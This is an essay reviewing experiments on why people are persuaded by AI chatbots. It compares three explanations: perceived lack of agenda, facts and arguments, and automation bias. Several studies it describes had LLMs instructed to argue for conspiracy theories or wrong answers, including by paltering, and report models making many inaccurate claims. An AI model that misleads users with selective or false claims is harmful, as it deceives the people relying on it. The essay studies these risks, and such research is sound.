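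Both mechanisms have the same effect as perceived disinterest, less resistance and a larger change of belief, so they are easily confused with it. But a speaker with no agenda can still provoke either kind of resistance. A man's sister may gain nothing if he stops smoking, and he may know that she is right about the risks and have no suspicion of her motives. He may still light another cigarette because she told him not to, or because he doesn't want to concede an argument they have been having for ten years.

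Conversely, perceived disinterest can matter even when changing one's mind wouldn't be embarrassing. The laptop shopper hasn't committed herself to either model and nobody is ordering her to buy one, but she still has reason to care about the salesman's commission. Researchers could separate the explanations by telling her that the chatbot's operator earns a commission. This should make the chatbot's advice less persuasive if she had assumed it was disinterested, but it shouldn't make changing her mind in front of the chatbot any more embarrassing.

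### What the experiments left out

Most of this research measured what people thought of a source or message, not whether they changed their minds about the subject. A reader can call a fact-check balanced and still believe the rumor it refutes, or change his mind because of a fact he remembers from an article he thought was slanted. In their experiments, Chae and Tewksbury found lower perceived bias among some Republicans but reported no accompanying gain in persuasion.

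Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, recorded behavior instead. She showed 1,450 Republicans invented social media posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. Participants could react to the posts, repost them or comment. On average, a fact-checking label reduced engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5 percent. AI labels reliably worked better than labels from independent fact-checkers, which had no reliable effect. Hegemann suggests, as a possible explanation, that Republicans may see AI as less biased. People might also scroll past a flagged post because they don't want to look foolish, whatever they believe about it.

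The customers in Garvey and colleagues' experiments had to decide whether to accept a price, which a person can do without believing anything the seller says. The experiments therefore support the idea that people see machines as having weak intentions, but they provide little evidence about how much people believe a machine's claims.

The settings were also unlike a conversation with a chatbot. Participants typically read a short item that someone else had chosen, and couldn't reply. Even in a study of conspiracy believers that PsyPost describes, the chatbot mainly offered headlines to click on and summaries to read. A real conversation could strengthen or weaken the effect. A user who has asked for advice may be less alert to persuasion than someone who gets a recommendation uninvited. But if the chatbot keeps answering her objections over several rounds of argument, she could become convinced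 that it is trying to change her mind.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* describes an experiment in which participants debated either a person or GPT-4, an LLM made by OpenAI, and afterward guessed which it had been. Those who thought their opponent was an AI had 37 percent higher odds of moving toward its position. The view predicts this, but the paper warns that the result is only a correlation. Participants guessed after the debate, so some may have lost the argument and then decided that their opponent argued too well to be a person. Others may have recognized GPT-4 by its style and found that style persuasive for reasons unrelated to its apparent lack of motive.

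### Two predictions

If the view is right, a machine label should help most where people suspect that human sources are biased. In the worked model, the listener never suspects the machine of having an agenda. Its advantage is 28 points over a human adviser she thinks is 90 percent likely to have one, but only 5 points over an adviser she thinks is 10 percent likely to. If the label helped equally in both cases, that would suggest another explanation, such as a general belief that machines know more.

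The evidence on this is mixed. Hegemann's results for Republicans fit the prediction, assuming they distrusted independent fact-checkers, but Waddell's results don't, since the label did no better on contentious stories. *AI fact-checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026), from the University of Colorado Boulder, describes two experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain. AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives, which is nearly the opposite of what one might expect. Conservatives responded about equally to both and relied more on the reputation of the news source.

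Jason Thatcher, one of the study's researchers, suggests that conservatives trust humans for being familiar and predictable, while progressives may trust the technology. If so, people's opinions of AI matter as much as their opinions of human sources. Those opinions may be changing quickly. Hegemann notes that in a 2020 study, AI fact-checks made Republicans more likely to share false information. A better test of the prediction would ask each participant how biased the human source seems, rather than infer it from party.

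The view also predicts that a motive cue, such as a notice that the retailer running a chatbot earns more on the expensive laptop, should weaken the chatbot's advantage. The same notice should make a salesman only a little less persuasive, because shoppers already suspect him. *Something Smells Fishy* (2025) gives some reason to expect people to respond to such a cue. It found that consumers' suspicions about a sales assistant's intent depend both on whether the assistant is human or AI and on information about the company that indirectly signals a wish to persuade.

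If the chatbot persuaded shoppers just as well when they knew about the retailer's profit, it would be hard to argue that they had believed the chatbot because it seemed to have no agenda. Researchers would first have to check that the shoppers had noticed the disclosure, since about half of Waddell's readers couldn't recall an ordinary byline.

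## The view that AI persuades through facts and arguments

AI may also persuade people by giving them good reasons, or reasons that look good. On this view, a shopper believes the chatbot because of what it told her about the laptops' batteries. She would have believed a well-informed salesman almost as readily if he had said the same things, and what she thinks of either one's motives matters little. The best evidence for this view comes from research on conspiracy theories. Many psychologists had doubted that facts could do much to change people's belief in them.

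### Changing the minds of conspiracy believers

Corrections usually reduce belief in conspiracy theories only modestly, and often less or not at all among committed believers. A common explanation is that these beliefs meet needs other than accuracy, such as group loyalty. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand challenged this explanation in 2024 with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked more than 2,100 people to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it, and then had GPT-4 argue against it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, according to Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024). It also fell, though by less, among people who considered the theory important to their identity. Two months later the effect was essentially unchanged.

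The researchers had told participants that the AI was neutral, so its perceived lack of agenda could explain this result just as well as the power of facts could.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed features of the conversation one at a time to find out which mattered. Their two experiments had 2,193 American participants. Each participant named a conspiracy theory and gave reasons for believing it. An AI model condensed the belief into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), usually before and after three rounds of chat. The average starting rating was about 81. The first experiment used GPT-4 and the second used GPT-5.2.

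| Experiment | Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| 1 | AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| 1 | Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| 1 | AI told not to use facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| 2 | Standard conversation | 14.6 |
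| 2 | One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| 2 | Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

The AI lost about two thirds of its effect when it could not use facts or reasoning. The researchers barred it from using counterevidence or alternative explanations, but told it to make clear that it thought the theory was false. It instead used stories, analogies and emotional appeals, such as comparing a theory to a game of telephone or asking people to think of the victims of September 11. Even the remaining 3.8-point drop probably overstates its effect, since people who chatted about pets, firefighters or medical care also lowered their ratings slightly.

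This result counts against the idea that people simply defer to an AI because they think it is impartial. Participants in the no-facts version read the same introduction as the others, which called the AI "neutral and non-judgmental", and the AI told them it disagreed with the theory. If apparent impartiality were enough to persuade people, the AI's disagreement alone should have changed their minds.

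Other features seemed to matter much less. When the researchers told the AI only to inform, it did far less to build rapport, but belief fell about as far. Replies half as long reduced belief at least as much. A single message that addressed the participant's own reasons had about 79 percent of the effect of a full conversation. Results were also similar in two more versions that measured belief differently.

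Costello and his coauthors also had an AI model rate the opening message of each conversation for 16 persuasive strategies. Belief fell further when the message rebutted the participant's claims with facts, and when it cited experts and credible sources. Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy had no clear association with how far belief fell. The result for citations suggests that source credibility may still matter, since a chatbot that cites the National Institute of Standards and Technology on how hot the steel in the Twin Towers became may gain some of the institute's credibility.

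If people respond to evidence, belief should fall most for weakly supported theories, and there are signs that it did. In the standard conversation of the first experiment, belief fell by 13.4 points for theories that a web-searching AI model classed as false or mostly false, compared with 11.0 for all theories. Average belief didn't fall among 17 people whose theories concerned MKUltra, a real secret CIA program. In the 2024 data, the effect was also larger among people who said they were willing to revise their beliefs in light of evidence. But they answered that question about 12 days after the conversation, so some may have described themselves as open-minded because they had recently changed their minds.

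### Announcing that the AI wants to persuade

In the version most relevant to perceived disinterest, the researchers told participants before the chat that the AI would try to persuade them that their conspiracy belief was not true. Belief still fell by 9.1 points, which was not significantly different from the drop after the standard conversation. Evidently, people don't have to think an AI is indifferent to what they conclude for it to persuade them.

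But the experiment was likely to detect only differences of at least about 6 to 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect. It would probably have missed a one-third drop in persuasiveness caused by the announcement. The results for the announced aim are compatible with anything from a loss of about half the effect to an increase of about a quarter. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that any of the features they removed could make a smaller contribution.

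Participants also learned from the announcement what the AI would try to do, but not who would gain if it succeeded, and the same introduction still described the AI as neutral. They may have thought that the chatbot wanted to persuade them but had nothing to gain, since nobody obviously profits when someone stops believing that NASA faked the moon landing. A harder test would be a chatbot that defended a vaccine and that participants knew the manufacturer had paid for.

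Before the conversation, participants had also rated their agreement with the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT". Combining their second experiment with the two from 2024, the researchers found that each extra point of trust on the seven-point scale added 2.1 points to the effect. People whose trust was one standard deviation below average still moved 10.7 points. Since these people tended to disagree with the statement, trust alone can't explain why they moved.

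Costello and his coauthors describe the contribution of trust as modest, but people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average moved 17.4 points, over 60 percent more than the low-trust group. Trust may not have caused this difference, since people who trust AI may be easier to persuade for other reasons. The statement also doesn't distinguish trust in an AI's accuracy from trust in its motives, so the result can't show how much perceived disinterest contributes.

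### The reasons participants gave

At the end of the first experiment, participants wrote a sentence or two about why the AI had or hadn't persuaded them. Those whose belief had fallen mostly praised its facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned its expertise or trustworthiness. The rest often complained of thin evidence or a lack of sources. Some of them said it was biased toward an "official story", and one wrote, "I have zero trust in AI".

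These answers fit the view that AI persuades mainly through facts, but the question invited answers about content by asking what participants had found persuasive about "the AI's comments". People are also unlikely to mention a suspicion they never had, even if its absence helped persuade them.

### More claims, less accuracy

Facts also seem to persuade people about politics. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 LLMs discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. They randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasive strategies. Concentrating on facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own values) and deep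 canvassing (relying on sympathetic listening and personal stories), both popular with researchers, did worse than the basic instruction.

Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75 percent among models that AI companies had trained themselves. Costello and his coauthors also cite an experiment from the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, in which AI canvassers became much less persuasive when researchers stopped them from making factual claims.

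More claims don't always make an AI more persuasive, though. The short replies in *Just the Facts* contained a third fewer claims than the long ones and worked at least as well. The number of specific factual claims in a conversation didn't predict how far belief fell. Belief did fall further when a larger share of the AI's claims were logical arguments, such as that thousands of people would have had to keep a faked moon landing secret for 50 years. Perhaps a loosely held opinion about policy shifts as considerations pile up, but a believer who has already given her reasons needs the right answers to them.

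A large number of claims could also persuade people who don't weigh each one, by making a chatbot look knowledgeable. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts. The political conversations lasted nine minutes on average. At that rate, people had about 20 seconds to read and consider each claim, and little time to look anything up.

Many of the claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate, but for that version of GPT-4o the share was only 62 percent when it was told to concentrate on facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. They also trained a separate model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose the chatbot's replies. This made openly available models more persuasive and slightly less accurate. They estimated that the most persuasive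 combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, with 30 percent of its claims inaccurate.

The researchers suspect that the false claims are a by-product of making so many claims, and don't themselves add to persuasion. A model was no more persuasive when they told it to make up information, but this is weak evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence is that conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. But even if false claims don't add to persuasion, people apparently didn't notice enough of them to become harder to persuade.

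### Arguing for conspiracies

If people can tell good evidence from bad, an AI should be more persuasive when it argues for the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans each chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to argue for or against it.

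The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.7 points when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the AI argued against it. With the standard version, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. In both experiments, participants thought the AI made stronger arguments and gave them more new information when it argued for the theory. Their trust in AI also rose more when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it.

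Participants rated the AI as about equally biased whichever side it took, and in the first experiment both average ratings were near the middle of the scale. So although the AI had just changed their minds, they didn't rate it as especially impartial afterward. This is some evidence that an AI doesn't need to seem disinterested to persuade people, but participants may have judged it differently while they were talking to it.

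The AI had some advantages when it argued for the truth. In the first experiment, changes in belief of 40 points or more were twice as common when it argued against the conspiracy. In the third, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate arguments. It still reduced belief about as much as before, by 11.2 points, but increased belief by only 4.8 points. Sometimes it started to defend a theory but ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate facts.

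But accurate facts can also mislead. In the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations rated most accurate, belief in the conspiracy still rose by 8 to 13 points, depending on the experiment. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues call this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. The adviser in the worked model palters by mentioning only the facts that favor the expensive laptop.

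After a pro-conspiracy conversation in the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted the first one's false claims. Belief in the conspiracy fell by 17.7 points, to slightly below where it had started. This shows that facts and arguments can reduce conspiracy belief as well as increase it, although the admission of deception may have contributed to the fall.

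### Unchecked facts and the need for trust

One objection is that few participants could have checked the facts. When a chatbot says that steel in the Twin Towers reached 1,000°C, a believer who accepts the figure must assume that the chatbot didn't invent it or leave out stronger facts on the other side. If she assumes this because she thinks the chatbot has no agenda, the facts depend on that belief to persuade her. The no-facts experiment can't rule this out, because changing many minds may take both good reasons and a source people trust.

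But people may need only a little trust to accept a fact from a chatbot. They have to think it isn't making things up, but they don't have to think it's impartial. Jurors accept evidence from a lawyer who is paid to argue for one side because they expect her to lose the case if the other side catches her lying. Some arguments require hardly any trust. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory can judge for herself whether thousands of people would keep a secret for 50 years, whoever raises the question.

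The AI persuaded participants who knew it was meant to change their minds, even though they had reason to suspect that it was selecting its facts. Either they found the facts convincing despite this suspicion, or they didn't take the selection into account. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. People who were led toward a conspiracy theory by accurate facts clearly didn't take selection into account enough, but nobody had told them beforehand that the AI was arguing for one side.

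Researchers could test the objection by varying both the chatbot's apparent interests and how easily people can check what it says. If people believe unchecked facts because the chatbot seems to have no agenda, a self-interested operator should reduce persuasion a lot when the facts are hard to check and much less when a link confirms each one. Label experiments test part of this by changing the supposed author of the same text.

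### What the transcripts add

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) make a related criticism based on transcripts of the 2024 conversations. They found that some participants resisted the chatbot because of their beliefs about it. One participant told the chatbot that it "takes anything that is written out or told to you as the truth". Others claimed that liberals program all chatbots. Wardle and her coauthors argue that researchers should measure people's mental models of a chatbot before the conversation, including their assumptions about what it knows and whose interests it serves. Otherwise, researchers may attribute an effect to an argument when the effect depends on how people see the source.

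Random assignment resolves part of this criticism. Participants' prior ideas about chatbots should have been about the same in the standard and no-facts conditions in *Just the Facts*, so those ideas can't explain why facts made such a difference. They could still explain why the same facts persuade some people and not others, which would fit the larger effect among people who trust AI.

The quoted objections also raise different concerns. A user who thinks that liberals programmed the chatbot suspects an agenda, while one who thinks that it believes whatever it reads may see poor judgment but no agenda. A chatbot could convince the second user that it had nothing to gain and still not persuade him. Because these remarks come from people who resisted, they can't show whether those who changed their minds had thought the chatbot was impartial or had never considered the matter.

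In an interview carried by To Vima, Rand described unpublished experiments that suggest beliefs about the source matter. A condescending chatbot was somewhat less effective at reducing conspiracy beliefs than a neutral or affirming one, but only when participants knew it was an AI. When the researchers told participants they were talking to an expert, condescension made no difference.

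## The view that people defer to machines as competent and effort-saving

A shopper might accept a chatbot's advice without considering its motives or weighing its reasons, because she assumes it knows more about laptops than she does or because she doesn't want to spend an hour checking. Psychologists call such over-reliance on automated output "automation bias". They first studied it with cockpit instruments, which people don't think of as having motives. If the same bias explains why people believe chatbots, the chatbots' perceived lack of an agenda may have little to do with it.

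Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that people follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of the error or think the system's judgment is better than their own. The report also cites people's preference for mental shortcuts. A shopper who wants to save effort might follow a chatbot's advice even if she thinks it has only a 70 percent chance of being right, because checking isn't worth the trouble to her.

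Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it. A shopper makes an error of omission if she misses a recall of a laptop's battery because the chatbot didn't mention it and she didn't check. She makes an error of commission if she follows the chatbot's advice to buy a laptop that is too heavy for her, although the product page gives its weight.

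The selective adviser in the worked model depends on errors of omission, because his case weakens if the shopper looks for the facts he left out. These errors don't look like persuasion, because the system has provided no information.

### Missed events and wrong instructions

In the best-known early experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform simulated flight tasks. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the details. Each of 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

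The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the correct information was on the same screen.

Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They also underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the tasks made more errors. This suggests that they were leaving work to the aid rather than assuming it was infallible.

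In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Having a partner didn't reduce either type of error, and neither did an order to verify every instruction or the word "Verify" on the screen. Students who learned about automation bias and the errors it causes followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with the usual training, but they missed as many unannounced events.

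Skitka then tested whether people prefer a computer's information when they have all the evidence in front of them. Seventy students imagined flying a plane with one failing engine. The computer identified one engine as the failing one, the gauges indicated the other, and Skitka told the students how reliable each source was. Over 18 choices, students generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had probably followed wrong instructions because they hadn't checked the gauges, not because they had checked them and trusted the computer more.

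Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, attributed errors of over-reliance on automation to how people divide their attention. People with several tasks pay less attention to the automated one and more to those they must do by hand. They found that both experts and novices make these errors. Their account fits a pilot better than a shopper who is only reading a chatbot's answer, though she may also have other things on her mind.

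### Agreeing without studying the advice

Jaap Dijkstra applied the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion, to people's agreement with expert systems. According to the model, people sometimes work through the arguments in a message and sometimes rely on simpler cues, such as who sent it. *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (Dijkstra, 1999) compared 36 people who always agreed with an expert system's wrong advice to 35 who disagreed at least once. Those who always agreed reported less mental effort, remembered less and found the cases easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and had simply trusted the system.

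Dijkstra grouped people by how they had behaved, so the experiment doesn't show that low effort caused them to agree. Neither this experiment nor his 1998 one with Liebrand and Timminga shows whether people trusted the system because it seemed impartial or because it seemed competent.

His result is also hard to attribute to persuasive arguments, because people who barely read the advice can't have been convinced by its reasoning. The conspiracy believers in *Just the Facts*, by contrast, changed their minds much less when the AI couldn't use facts. The results may differ because people defer on questions they have no strong views about, but need reasons to give up a belief they already hold.

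### Appreciation and aversion

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often, though not always, gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. They called this algorithm appreciation. They measured it using weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer toward the advice. For example, if a shopper expects a battery to last eight hours, hears an estimate of 12 and changes her own to nine, the advice has a weight of 0.25.

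Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports that people become more averse to algorithms after seeing them make errors, even when the algorithms outperform humans overall. Beliefs about competence can explain both tendencies if people expect machines to be very accurate and are disappointed when they err. Perceived disinterest explains the aversion less easily, since an error alone doesn't suggest that a machine serves someone's interests.

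In some settings, aversion to AI advice is a more common problem than deference to it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an identification task with samples from the United States Military Academy and the general public. Participants wrongly switched to the AI's answer in 9.0 percent of cases in one sample and 3.9 percent in the other. In both samples, they rejected correct advice more often than they wrongly switched.

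Experts can also give up a correct judgment. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made 560 assessments of tissue samples with an AI's help. In 38 of them, about 7 percent, they replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one that the AI suggested, and in 29 the AI's advice corrected a mistake. Since the AI was often right, pathologists must have switched to a wrong answer in more than 7 percent of the cases where its advice was wrong. The rate stayed the same under time pressure, although it should have risen if people defer to save effort. The errors did seem to become larger.

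### Reliance on advice from LLMs

Research shows that people adjust to an LLM's accuracy, but mostly when someone tells them whether it was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then consulted an adviser, GPT-4.5, about five of them. The researchers had told the LLM to argue for particular answers.

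In their third experiment, with 420 students, the adviser was right in all of the first four consultations for some students and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth, it argued for a wrong answer to the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Some students had a conversation with it, while others saw only its answer, under the words "The LLM Assistant says". The table gives the percentage of students who adopted the wrong answer.

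| Type of advice | Told the correct answers? | Adviser right the first four times | Adviser wrong the first four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67 | 21 |
| Conversation | No | 38 | 48 |
| Answer only | Yes | 25 | 6 |
| Answer only | No | 19 | 16 |

When students learned the correct answer after each consultation, they relied much more on an adviser with a good record. Without this feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference, since the gap between 38 and 48 percent could easily be due to chance. Chatbot users often get no such feedback.

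The results also suggest that deference has limits. Overall, 42 percent of students changed their answers after a conversation, but only 17 percent did after being given an answer without reasons. The arguments seem to have added a lot, even though they were for something false. But these students had started out 95 percent confident on average, and a shopper with no opinion about laptops might accept a bare recommendation more readily. When students in an earlier experiment without feedback had conversations about the questions they were least sure of, they changed about 89 percent of their answers.

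Jones and colleagues also found that students who enjoyed effortful thinking resisted best. This fits the view that people defer to save effort, but these students may also have been better at spotting bad arguments.

In the fourth experiment, students followed LLM advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent of the time. The humans and the LLMs made their own arguments, so the LLMs may simply have argued better. The instructions for the first experiment didn't say that the adviser was an LLM, so the students' beliefs about machines may not explain the LLM's success there.

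*The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment in which people researched consumer products with either an LLM-based search tool or an ordinary search engine. Those with the LLM tended to accept its first answer, even on difficult tasks where it was often wrong. In another experiment, people answering medical questions checked facts significantly less when they could use AI.

But people don't hand over everything they can. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people which of three AI advisers they would use for various tasks. People chose none of the three 12 percent of the time when the adviser would only give advice, and 38 percent of the time when it would act on their behalf. If they mainly wanted to save effort, they should have been more willing to use an adviser that would act for them.

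### The annotation experiment

Bengio and colleagues also cite a much larger experiment as evidence of automation bias. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. On each screen, participants saw a figure "according to the AI" and had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had actually prepared the figures themselves and included deliberate errors.

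Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one of the AI's figures as wrong. They accepted more wrong figures than the others did, presumably because rejecting a figure meant more work. But they also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68 percent compared with 66 percent).

This finding may have little to do with machines, since someone checking a colleague's figures would have the same reason to avoid typing. Every figure carried the AI label, so the experiment can't show whether people would have treated a human's figures differently.

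About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with more favorable attitudes accepted more wrong figures, and skeptics were more accurate. This may be because people who like AI think it is more competent, but it may also be because they think it is more impartial.

The first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, but this made no meaningful difference to how they treated the next seven. Bengio and colleagues say that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behavior, which this experiment doesn't support. This may be because nobody told participants which figures were wrong, as in the experiments where Jones and colleagues gave no feedback.

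### How to tell competence from disinterest

If people defer to machines because machines seem competent or save effort, the resulting errors should persist even when nobody has a motive to mislead, and they do. In the flight simulator, students using the aid missed gauges even though nobody stood to gain from their mistakes.

*In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI* (Allan, Oren and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result from a memory test. Participants looked at pictures of household scenes, then answered questions about them with help from an AI or a human partner. They followed either partner more when told it was right eight times out of ten rather than six. The AI and the human were equally accurate, but participants considered the AI more reliable relative to their own memory. A human partner had no obvious reason to mislead them about a household scene, so participants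 probably thought the AI was better at the task. The AI's advantage disappeared in a second experiment, in which each answer came with an estimate of how likely it was to be right.

These experiments show that people can over-rely on machines even when a human and a machine don't differ in motive, but not that motive is unimportant when a human adviser has one. In a memory test, the human partner seems to have no more of an agenda than the AI, so the experiment leaves out the difference in motive that is supposed to make the shopper prefer a chatbot to a salesman.

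People who defer to save effort should also make fewer errors when checking is easy. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 82 percent of errors that were slips in a figure, such as two swapped digits, but only 31 percent of those that required understanding the rules for reporting emissions. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice when checking was more worthwhile, and rejected more wrong LLM answers when they had sources. Easy checking isn't enough to prevent errors, though, since the students in the flight simulator only had to look at another part of the screen.

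More information can even make people less careful. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75 percent of the time. Richer displays made participants agree with it more often without helping them tell good advice from bad. They followed 77.4 percent of the correct advice, up from 67.8 percent, but rejected only 35.4 percent of the wrong advice, down from 43.8 percent.

Making a claim easy to check doesn't separate the two views very well, because a suspected motive also matters less when people can easily check the claim. A better test is to hold people accountable for their decisions. A shopper who has to justify a purchase to her boss has more reason to check a chatbot's advice, but no new information about whom the chatbot serves. If she then relies on it less, she was relying on it at least partly to save effort.

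There isn't much evidence about this yet. Bengio and colleagues report that the size of automation bias appears to vary with accountability. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias when experts did tasks that resembled their real work. The survey suggests that participants in other studies had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly, but the experts' greater knowledge may also explain the difference. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a 75 pence bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, but that may not have been much of an incentive.

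### Accurate or impartial

Rating scales often don't separate the two views because "objective" can mean either accurate or impartial. A retailer's chatbot could describe every laptop correctly and still recommend the one with the highest profit margin. A shopper who calls it objective might mean its descriptions, its recommendations or both. Researchers could instead ask shoppers whether the chatbot can identify when a cheaper laptop is better, and whether it would then recommend that laptop over a more profitable one.

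People also find it hard to tell incompetence from an agenda. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, some students had an adviser that was wrong in each of the first four conversations, and they learned the correct answer each time. On a seven-point scale, they rated how likely it was that the adviser had made mistakes at 5.7, and that someone had told it to mislead them at 5.9. A poor record can therefore make an adviser seem both less competent and less impartial, and an experiment that varies only the record can't show which belief matters.

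The two beliefs can also work together. The shopper may not bother to check the chatbot's advice because she can't think of anyone who would want to mislead her. A motive cue might then give her a reason to check, making her rely on the chatbot less even if she still thinks it knows a lot about laptops.

If people rely on a chatbot mainly because it seems competent, information about its accuracy should affect them more than a motive cue does. Jones and Allan and their colleagues showed that accuracy information can change how much people rely on advice, but they didn't compare it with a motive cue. To compare the two, researchers could start with shoppers who believe that a chatbot is disinterested and right 80 percent of the time. They could tell some shoppers that it is right only 60 percent of the time, and others that there is an even chance that a retailer has set it to recommend the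 expensive laptop to everyone. The comparison would be fair because, in the worked model, either piece of information should lower a shopper's belief in the recommendation from 0.80 to 0.60.

If shoppers responded strongly to the accuracy figure but barely to the news about the retailer, they had probably been relying on the chatbot's competence. If they responded about equally to both, its apparent lack of an agenda had mattered too. Shoppers who mainly wanted to avoid the work of comparing laptops might not respond much to either.

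## Do people think chatbots are disinterested?

If most users think a chatbot serves the company behind it, perceived disinterest can't explain much of its influence. When pollsters ask Americans directly, only about a third call AI neutral or trust it to be unbiased. But after talking to a chatbot, people rarely say it tried to manipulate them.

Both findings could be true of the same person, because a pollster's question reminds people of a company's motives, while using a chatbot usually doesn't. Surveys may therefore overstate how suspicious people are when they aren't being surveyed.

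### Ratings after a live conversation

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity, the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT and some with another participant, while a control group got no advice. The experiment had 572 participants, including the human advisers. The researchers told people truthfully whether their adviser was a human or an LLM, and promised to carry out the winner's decision with real money.

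People rated the LLM as more trustworthy than the human advisers, at 5.64 compared with 4.35 on a seven-point scale. This difference of 0.92 standard deviations is large for this kind of research. The score averaged ratings of four statements: that the adviser consistently gave its best answer, was honest, was competent, and "was loyal to me and had motives that were in my best interest". Only the last statement is about motives, and Maier and colleagues didn't report its score separately.

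The score may mostly reflect how competent the adviser seemed. It correlated at 0.80 with ratings of the LLM's rationality, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The LLM also had more opportunity to look competent, because it wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the humans, and was much more likely to give facts and reasons.

Another question came closer to measuring suspicion. People rated on a five-point scale whether the adviser had tried to manipulate them. The average was 1.41 for the LLM and 1.58 for the human advisers, so hardly anyone suspected either, and the difference was not significant. But the human advisers had nothing to gain from the donation. The experiment shows that people seldom suspect a chatbot they have just talked to, but it did not compare the chatbot with a salesperson on commission.

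People who thought the LLM less rational were also more likely to think it manipulative (a correlation of −0.40). For human advisers, the two ratings were almost unrelated (−0.04). Perhaps people judge a person's reasoning and intentions separately but form a single impression of a chatbot. If so, people would also assume that a chatbot that reasons well has good motives. However, so few people suspected manipulation that a handful of them could have produced much of this pattern.

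The extra trust didn't change how much people donated. Donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the LLM, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was significant. This is only weak evidence that trust doesn't matter, because the researchers hadn't told the advisers to argue for any particular amount. When advisers did suggest an amount, the LLM's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90.

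The LLM seems to have adapted to the person it was advising. When the researchers asked it to make the decision without a conversation, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. People may have trusted it partly because it went along with them, but an adviser who does that has little effect on people's decisions.

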